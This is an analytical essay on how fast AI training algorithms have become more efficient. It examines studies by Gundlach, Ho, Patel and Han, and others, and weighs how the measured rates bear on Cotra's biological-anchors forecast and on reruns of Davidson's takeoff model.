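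Gundlach and colleagues count no innovations from before 2017, so their starting date is somewhat arbitrary. The same 3,360x gain gives a halving time of 11 months counted from 2012, 9 months from 2014 and 6 months from 2017. When one change accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress, the average rate depends a lot on how many earlier years without counted innovations are included. The rough agreement with the eight-month estimate is therefore not very strong evidence for either figure.

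### One series of models, two rates of progress

If an innovation's value grows with compute, measured progress can continue after researchers stop inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who adopts a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts and then changes nothing except the training compute, which grows 4.1x a year.

An LSTM falls further behind as the models grow, so the gain measured against LSTMs rises by 63% a year. An ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, scales just as well as the new models. Measured against that baseline, the gain is 2x at the start and stays there. If the first model in the series is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, a number chosen only for illustration, the next few years look like this:

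| Years later | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1,000x | 2x |
| 1 | 4.1x | 1,630x | 2x |
| 2 | 17x | 2,660x | 2x |
| 3 | 69x | 4,330x | 2x |

A rise of 63% a year is a halving time of 17 months. Measured against dense transformers, the halving time is infinite.

Both baselines are legitimate. Comparing with the LSTM shows how much compute 2012 methods would need to match today's models, while comparing with the dense transformer shows whether current methods are improving. Only the second comparison helps a developer estimate how much less compute next year's training run will need. Gundlach and colleagues warn that rapid progress measured from an old baseline does not guarantee any progress over current models.

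The example assumes that the benefit of mixture-of-experts stays at 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. Their estimates conflict, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale, but if either study is right, the last column of the table should rise too.

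Byrnes relies on this effect in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects a few old innovations. One reader objected in the comments that Ho and colleagues' dataset includes many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models did no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the formula should show no progress among them.

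The objection is right in principle, but the data may be too weak for the formula to do this reliably. Ho and colleagues' preferred version gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. If the true exponents differ, the formula could attribute the transformer's growing advantage to a faster yearly trend, because transformers became more common and larger over the years. The researchers also tried formulas with separate exponents for transformers, and these predicted losses about as well, so the dataset cannot settle the matter. Ho himself gives quite a lot of weight to the experimental results.

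Forethought works out what happens to a developer whose budget never grows, using the first version of the experiments. Between 2017 and 2025 the gain is 21,400x for developers who keep up with the growth in compute, a halving time of about 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP it is 155x, or 13 months. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the transformer itself, which is a single step. Without it, the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues assign to their other changes between 2017 and 2023 would mean a halving time of more than four years. (That leaves out better training text and anything else they did not test.)

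The implications for future progress are less clear. If progress depended on growing compute in the past, it should slow down when compute stops growing. But Forethought points out that a larger compute budget may also let researchers find improvements that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales, and past rates are little guide to how many of those exist. Larger experiments also make scale-dependent innovations easier to find, because a method that is 100 times better stands out even when researchers implement it badly.

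Readers of Byrnes's post also complained that the experiments cover only a handful of innovations. One listed more than a dozen others from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that the reader credits with a gain of about 2x. One of the paper's researchers replied that the study covers work only up to the first half of 2023, as does the estimate it tries to explain. That is a fair answer for the 22,000x, but the experiments provide little evidence about progress since then.

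### Better text or better training recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text. This keeps differences in data from affecting the comparison, but it also leaves out gains from better data, which may be the largest source of recent progress. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. His best guess of 10x a year implies that the newer model's methods are about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data explains much of the gap and scale-dependent innovations much of the rest, though he isn't sure the two fully account for it.

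Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han that tests data and methods separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe, meaning a model design and its training settings, and one public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a much larger web crawl.

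They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and choosing the best model size for each combination and budget. Losses are not comparable between models trained on different texts, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12.0x gain and the newer recipe a 3.7x gain.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Halving time |
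|---|---|---|---|
| Newer text only | 12.0x | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Newer recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x | 38 months |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44x | 1.88x | 13 months |
| Both, as measured | about 15x | 1.57x | 18 months |

The last two rows should agree if the gains are independent. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the text and one for the recipe accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. But the model with both the newest text and the newest recipe improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57x a year. That is about 15x over six years, not much more than the 12x from better text alone. One standard deviation either way on the combined rate gives a range of 11x to 20x, still far below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains. As with the ablations, multiplying exaggerates the total, so 18 months is a better estimate of the halving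 time than 13.

All four halving times are longer than the eight months estimated from published losses. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rates may be too low, and the most important is scale. Much of the work on training recipes since 2019 went into keeping very large runs stable and within the chips' memory. Such improvements help little at 10^19 FLOP but may be essential in a run millions of times larger. The experiment also leaves out better tokenisers, text written by AI models, and private data that companies buy from experts.

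The split between text and recipes is also less certain than its error bars indicate. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, and they used published settings for OLMo 2 but fitted their own for the other recipes. They also chose one dataset to represent each year's text. Models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile includes many patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer programs, which don't help much with questions about everyday web prose. The ranking might be quite different on a test of programming or law.

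Byrnes's figures for nanochat also give better text more credit than better learning methods, but they were guesses and do not confirm the experiment.

### Whether most algorithmic progress is data progress

Ho thinks the best case for the importance of data comes from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. In 2025, Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's much more capable Qwen3. By his account, the two have nearly the same design and training method, but Qwen3 was trained on far more mathematics, programming and question-answering text, much of it written by other models to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

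Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year, much of it from AI developers. The data are therefore probably valuable, but this doesn't show how much compute they save. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and suggests training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran roughly this experiment, and the result matched his expectation, at least for small models.

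The argument applies better to benchmark scores than to the eight-month estimate. Byrnes argues in the comments on his post that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed test text. Also, most of the models behind the eight-month estimate were trained on the test's official training text, which doesn't change from year to year, though some were trained on other text too.

For the same reason, the shortfall in Gundlach and colleagues' total is not an estimate of the gain from data. Fogelson, a co-author, replied to readers who took it that way that the team does not claim data must fill the gap, and that the paper is not meant to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

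One of Byrnes's readers objected that progress from AI-written training data is really algorithmic, because better algorithms produce the data. The reader gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself. Similarly, a large collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers was of limited use until developers had a training method that could use them. In such cases, neither the data nor the method would have produced much of the gain alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Patel and Han's experiment avoids this problem only because all of its data is ordinary public text.

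Ho doubts that distillation fully explains the fast progress. It can save a great deal of compute, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. Writing in 2026, he does think that data explains better than scale why capabilities improved over the previous year, when training compute did not grow much. Scale-dependent innovations should bring little extra gain when compute grows so little.

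It is often impossible to tell from published models whether a gain came from better algorithms or different training data. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, needed only about a tenth as much compute as the 2023 models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The reader saw this as a large algorithmic gain that nobody could find in the Gopher paper. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Separating the two explanations would require training Gopher's design on the text used for one of the newer models, or the reverse.

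### Whether better data still helps in large models

The 12x gain comes from small models, which have limited capacity, so learning from spam or garbled text crowds out something useful. Large models have capacity to spare, and they need so much text that strict filtering can leave too little, so the developer has to train on the same pages many times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared a raw sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for increasing lengths of time, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text.

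For the smallest models, the raw text looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five, because these models kept learning from the larger collection after they had learned what they could from the smaller, filtered ones. Large models also benefited from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. These pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can learn from that without getting worse at predicting normal text.

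The gain from filtering therefore seems to shrink as compute grows. To estimate when it disappears, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison for one filter, RefinedWeb, with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then extrapolated to an archive of 240 trillion tokens. They estimated that the gain would disappear near 10^30 FLOP, whether they assumed a fixed amount of training text per parameter or four passes through the archive.

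That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for the largest training runs, so filtering should still help for now. The projection also extrapolates far, since the full archive is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, post-training, or data improvements other than filtering, such as paying experts to write new material, which adds to a company's supply of text instead of removing some of it.

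Patel and Han expect their data gain to shrink in larger models for much the same reason, while Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some design changes help more as scale increases. The split of 12.0x to 3.7x could therefore be quite different, or even reversed, at the scale of the largest models. Nobody has published the same experiment near that scale.

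## The measured rates set against the anchor assumptions

Cotra's compute requirements start from 2020 algorithms. If efficiency had kept doubling every eight months since then, as in the language-model estimate, reaching the same performance would take 512 times less compute in 2026 than in 2020. At Cotra's fastest assumed rate, it would take 8 times less.

| Halving time | Origin | Halvings per year | Gain from 2020 to 2026 |
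|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimated, language models | 1.5 | 512x |
| 9 months | Estimated, image classifiers | 1.33 | 256x |
| 16 months | Measured, image classifiers | 0.75 | 23x |
| 2 years | Medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors | 0.5 | 8x |
| 3 years | Short-horizon and genome anchors | 0.33 | 4x |
| 3.5 years | Lifetime anchor | 0.29 | 3.3x |

The gap between 512x and 8x is a factor of 64. At the recent growth rate of about 4.5x a year, the largest training runs take a little under three years to grow 64-fold. At the slower rate Cotra assumed after 2025, they would take almost seven years.

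Both measured gains are partly extrapolated. The language-model data end in 2023 and the data on retrained image models end in 2019, so the figures of 512x and 23x are right only if efficiency kept improving at the same pace.

A 2-year halving time falls just inside the 95% interval for image classifiers and the widest interval for language models (converted to 95%), which both end at 25 months. It falls outside the interval for the preferred language-model formula, which ends at about 15 months. The 3-year and 3.5-year assumptions fall outside all of these intervals. Cotra gave the anchors with those assumptions 35 of the 90 percentage points of weight she gave to all six.

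But the intervals don't account for selection bias, which in Whitfill's simulation made a true halving time of 18 months look like 9 months. Patel and Han measured a halving time of 18 months when they trained old and new recipes on old and new text. If that figure is right, the 2-year halving time Cotra assumed for some anchors was only a little too long, and the 3-year halving time she assumed for others was twice as long as it should have been.

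### How much of the gap comes from the ImageNet figure

Cotra's halving times differ from eight months for two reasons. She started from the 16-month ImageNet figure, and she then lengthened it. Halvings per year add up, so they can divide the gap between the two:

from 8 to 16 months: 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 halvings a year

from 16 months to 3 years: 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42 halvings a year

About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from relying on the ImageNet figure, and one third from lengthening it. For the 2-year anchors, the ImageNet figure accounts for three quarters. Even if Cotra had used the ImageNet figure of 16 months unchanged, she would have assumed half the pace later estimated for language models.

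Nobody had published an estimate for language models in 2020, so most of the gap reflects the evidence Cotra had. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, did report faster halving times for translation, but the 4-month figure covered only one year and the 6-month figure only three. A forecaster in 2020 had good reasons to prefer the seven-year ImageNet record.

The split also depends on the halving time for language models being eight months. If it were actually a year, relying on ImageNet would account for less than 40% of the gap to three years, and the lengthening would account for the rest.

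### A faster rate soon meets the ceilings

Cotra capped the total gain from better algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. At her own rates, the requirements take 20 to 33 years to reach those ceilings. At eight months, a ceiling of two orders of magnitude takes

2 × 3.32 × 8 = 53 months, or 4.4 years

If the compute needed for training halves about every eight months, it falls by three orders of magnitude in 6.6 years, four in 8.9 and five in 11.1. At that rate, counting from 2020, the total reduction the biological anchors report assumes this century for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would have been reached by mid-2024.

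A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the forecast date. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expects a $1 billion training run in 2025, and her figures imply that 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million in 2020. If computing became four times cheaper by 2025, $1 billion would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. (That is also the size of the largest known training runs, so her forecast of physical compute was close.)

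In Cotra's forecast, cheaper chips and bigger budgets add 0.9 doublings a year after 2025. The table gives the year a developer can afford each median requirement, assuming algorithmic progress also starts in 2025.

| Anchor | Cotra's rate and ceiling | 8 months, same ceiling | 8 months, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon neural network | 2036 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2043 | 2042 | 2035 |
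| Long-horizon neural network | 2051 | 2051 | 2040 |

For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, the faster rate brings the date forward by one year with the ceiling in place and by about eight years without it. The long-horizon date does not change unless the ceiling changes too, because at Cotra's rate the requirement reaches its ceiling just before a developer can afford it. These dates ignore the gradual slowdown near a ceiling. They also ignore the cap on spending at 1% of GDP, which would start to matter in the early 2040s and delay the later dates.

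Hadshar's tests with the actual spreadsheet are consistent with this. Lengthening the halving times from the 2022 forecasting tournament by a factor of about 1.7 did not significantly change the output.

Anyone who puts a measured rate into Cotra's model must therefore also choose new ceilings, and the measurements provide little help with that because they only describe how fast efficiency has improved so far. A gain of 512x would show that a ceiling of 100x was too low for language models, but not whether the right ceiling is 10,000x or a billion.

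The faster rate also makes the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, hard to defend. Dividing its median of 10^28 FLOP by 512 gives 2 × 10^25, about a twenty-fifth of the compute used in the largest known runs. Even if the reduction stops at Cotra's ceiling, the median is 10^26, which developers have already passed without producing a transformative model. At her 3.5-year rate, the median would be 3 × 10^27, which is still out of reach. So a forecaster who adopts the eight-month rate should also give the lifetime anchor less weight, which makes the forecast a little later and offsets part of the faster rate's effect.

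### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

The most detailed rerun uses a successor to Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). Davidson's model sets the compute requirement by her method, as the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains, but also accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research. It originally predicted that AI would be able to do all economically valuable tasks by about 2040.

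John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) replaces the original growth rates with Epoch AI's. In the original, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's figures are 4x to 5x a year for physical compute and about 3x for algorithms, which Crox combines into roughly 12x a year for effective compute.

The model has no fixed halving time to replace. Efficiency depends on how fast research inputs grow, and each doubling of those inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get 3x a year, Crox had to assume that the inputs grow 2.4x a year:

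2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0

He also made a change unrelated to the halving time, cutting the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

| Version of the model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With the lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moves the date by eight years, and the new growth rates alone move it by five to six. Crox's headline date of about 2030 comes from three further scenarios, worked out partly by hand, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. In the central and conservative scenarios, growth slows as training runs become too expensive.

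Crox calls the update to the growth rates straightforward and the new requirement more debatable. To calculate the requirement, he estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox put the current models at about 10^27 FLOP and calculated that reaching 100% would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence, though he cites tests in which models matched human researchers who had a few hours.

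Setting the requirement this way makes past algorithmic progress matter less. The 10^27 already includes a gain of 3x a year since 2022. If the true gain had been smaller, current models would have less effective compute, and the requirement calculated from them would fall by the same factor. The remaining gap would stay the same, so only the future rate would affect the date.

### Alexander's verdict

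In February 2026 Scott Alexander concluded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithmic progress. He writes that she and Davidson assumed a rate of 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%, and that effective compute grew 10.7x a year in total, not the assumed 3.6x. He writes that Davidson's model gives AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans, in 2030 when the figures are corrected. He thinks correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations.

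The 30% is a fair summary of Cotra's rates. Her halving times correspond to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, and their weighted average of 2.4 years corresponds to 33%. A gain of 200% means that efficiency triples each year, which is a halving time of 7.6 months.

Alexander's other figures, 3.6x and 10.7x a year for total growth, don't match Crox's text, which gives 2.5x and about 12x. The difference affects how much of the underestimate is due to algorithms. Measured in doublings per year, the increase from 1.3x to 3x for algorithms explains 77% of the gap between Alexander's two totals but only 53% of the gap between Crox's. Faster growth in physical compute explains the rest.

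Cotra's forecast also has no single yearly growth rate. According to Hadshar, Cotra expected spending on the largest run to double about every six months, or 4x a year, until 2025. With her assumptions about prices, and if her algorithmic rates already applied in those years, effective compute would have grown about 7x a year. After 2025, when she expected spending to double only every two years, the same calculation gives 2.5x. Epoch AI estimates that spending actually grew about 2.6x a year, so until 2025 her high forecast for spending partly offset her low forecast for algorithms.

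The 2030 date comes from combining Epoch AI's numbers with Crox's lower requirement. Alexander attributes it to Epoch AI's numbers and does not mention the lower requirement, but those numbers alone move Davidson's model only to late 2034. Crox never reran Cotra's own spreadsheet, so his result is no evidence that correcting one input would have fixed her forecast. With her ceilings in place, that correction would hardly have changed the medium- and long-horizon dates.

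Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, whereas pushing the frontier is hard and leaves more room for improvement. He cites later research in which the measured pace varies tenfold with the difficulty of the target. If he means Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, nearly all of that spread comes from a single extreme threshold. His explanation may still be right, since progress measured by benchmark scores is often faster, but this evidence for it is poor.

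Alexander is more convincing on how Cotra handled uncertainty. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and he agrees with Hobbhahn that using fixed halving times contributed to this. He suggests that if she had used probability distributions instead, a formal analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

In Cotra's model, though, using a distribution for the halving time would have had little effect on the medium-horizon date if the ceiling stayed fixed. Varying the halving time from eight months to three years moves that date only between 2042 and 2045, compared with 2035 to 2045 without the ceiling. Hobbhahn's criticism applies at least as strongly to the ceilings, which Cotra also entered as single numbers, with less evidence.

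### Two revisions from 2022

In the forecasting tournament that Hadshar used, the superforecasters' predictions imply a halving time of 1.6 years, shorter than any of Cotra's. Their predictions still led to a later forecast. When Hadshar put the median predictions into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, whereas Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050.

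The superforecasters' dates were late because they expected much less spending and more expensive chips. One team's median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was $25 million. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. The late dates are therefore weak evidence for Cotra's halving times.

The forecasters' reasoning about algorithms is more useful. Those who expected fast progress assumed the 44-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet would continue at the same pace, which gives about 380x over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and nearly 10,000x by 2030. Others pointed out that nobody had submitted a new record to OpenAI's public list and that developers cared more about accuracy than about reducing training computation. Some also thought there must be a minimum amount of computation needed to train a good image classifier. Most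 of these doubts concern image classification, where researchers had largely stopped competing for efficiency, and are little evidence about the training of large language models.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). The reasons she ranked highest were about what the first transformative model would need to be able to do. She no longer thought it would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can. Automating most of the work in AI research could be enough, because the resulting systems would then speed up everything else. She also thought such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short-horizon training more plausible.

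A commenter asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and others thought newer data suggested one year. Another commenter replied that Hernandez and Brown seemed to be the only source on the question. Cotra's ten-year revision resembles Crox's second change more than his first, because much of the shift in both cases came from deciding that the goal needed less compute.

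### Whether the inputs can produce any date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time of its release, changing each input to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. He has also argued that replacing only her distribution of compute requirements with one he finds reasonable gives roughly the same date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and long-standing critic of the forecast, objected that this is bad methodology. He asked why, if the same framework can yield 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He thought working with the model had changed his own intuitions, but admitted that this is hard to establish. He sees a model as a tool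 for stating and refining intuitions, and sometimes for changing them.

The reruns support a good part of Yudkowsky's objection. Kokotajlo reached 2030 by changing the requirement, Crox by changing the requirement and the growth rates, and in Alexander's account changing the growth rates alone was enough. Since three different corrections give the same date, we cannot tell from the date which one was right. Crox and Alexander were also writing after many people in the field had come to expect AGI around 2030, and Alexander counts the match with current opinion in the model's favour. That match gives the model little support, because its users can adjust the inputs so freely.

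Still, some inputs are better constrained by evidence than others. Growth in spending and physical compute is fairly well documented. Halving times have wide error bars, but several groups have estimated them, and almost all central estimates for overall algorithmic progress are shorter than two years. The compute requirement for transformative AI is not based on any measurement, and Cotra's six anchors spread it over thirteen orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against that input and the ceilings than against the halving time.

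Alexander disagrees that the requirement matters so much. He argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the differences between horizons matter little when there are around twelve orders of magnitude to cross. He may be right that the extremes cancel out on average, but he is wrong about the horizons, because Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of his twelve. In the calculation above, with Cotra's own rates, those medians give dates 15 years apart.

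### Why the measured rates may not apply to the anchors

Even a perfectly measured halving time for language models from 2012 to 2023 would not be the number Cotra needed. Her requirements assume 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer. The eight-month estimate includes the gain from switching to the transformer, so applying it to her requirements would count that gain twice. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the other changes they counted between 2017 and 2023 give a halving time of more than four years, longer than any Cotra assumed. But that figure leaves out better training text and everything since 2023, and estimates from benchmark scores for recent years give far shorter halving times.

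Her 2020 requirements also allow for two to five years of work on the problem, so they may already include some of the progress of the early 2020s. At the eight-month rate, two years of progress amount to 8x and five years to 181x, a large part of the 512x. It is unclear from her definition whether her requirements for later years include the same allowance. If they do, it cancels out and does not affect the comparison of rates.

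It is also unclear whether better training text should count as incremental progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra's description of such progress as improving "architectures and learning algorithms", with no mention of data. Patel and Han's experiment gives a halving time of 38 months for those improvements alone, very close to her 3-year assumption. But a forecast of when a training run becomes affordable should count better text too, because a developer who needs less compute can afford the run just as early whether the savings come from text or algorithms.

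The anchors also concern far larger training runs than those behind the estimates. Most of the language models in Ho and colleagues' data used less than 10^22 FLOP, while the anchors' medians range from 10^28 to 10^41. Some gains grow with scale and others shrink. The projected benefit of filtering web text, for example, disappears near 10^30 FLOP, which is below the 2020 medians of five of the six anchors. Crox adds that developers tune many settings for one model or family of models, and that the gains from this tuning may not carry over to later models. He also suggests that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on compute, in which case no single halving time would apply at all scales.

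The switch to Hoffmann's scaling law, which calls for smaller models and more text, shows how a measured gain can fail to lower the compute requirement. Ho and colleagues count the switch as algorithmic progress, but in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* the same law pushes the requirement up. Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows with its size to the power 0.8, whereas under the new law data grows in proportion to size. Since she sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, a brain-sized model needs more data under the new law and therefore more compute.

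A commenter found it strange that learning to train models more efficiently should make a forecast later. This is a good objection to fixing the size of the model, but not to the measured gain. A developer could use the discovery to reach the same ability with a smaller model, which Cotra's method cannot directly represent. Her compute requirement is therefore not quite the same quantity as the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so a halving time for one may not hold for the other.

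Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks has been only partly tested. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a rate of 6x a year from 38 benchmarks. This is faster than the estimates from predicting text, which is some evidence against her worry. But developers also work directly on many of those benchmarks, and a combined score can rise quickly while one necessary skill lags behind. Cotra argued that the slowest skill to improve would eventually dominate the cost of training. Testing this would require measuring separate halving times for skills such as language, vision and motor control in models trained to do all of them.
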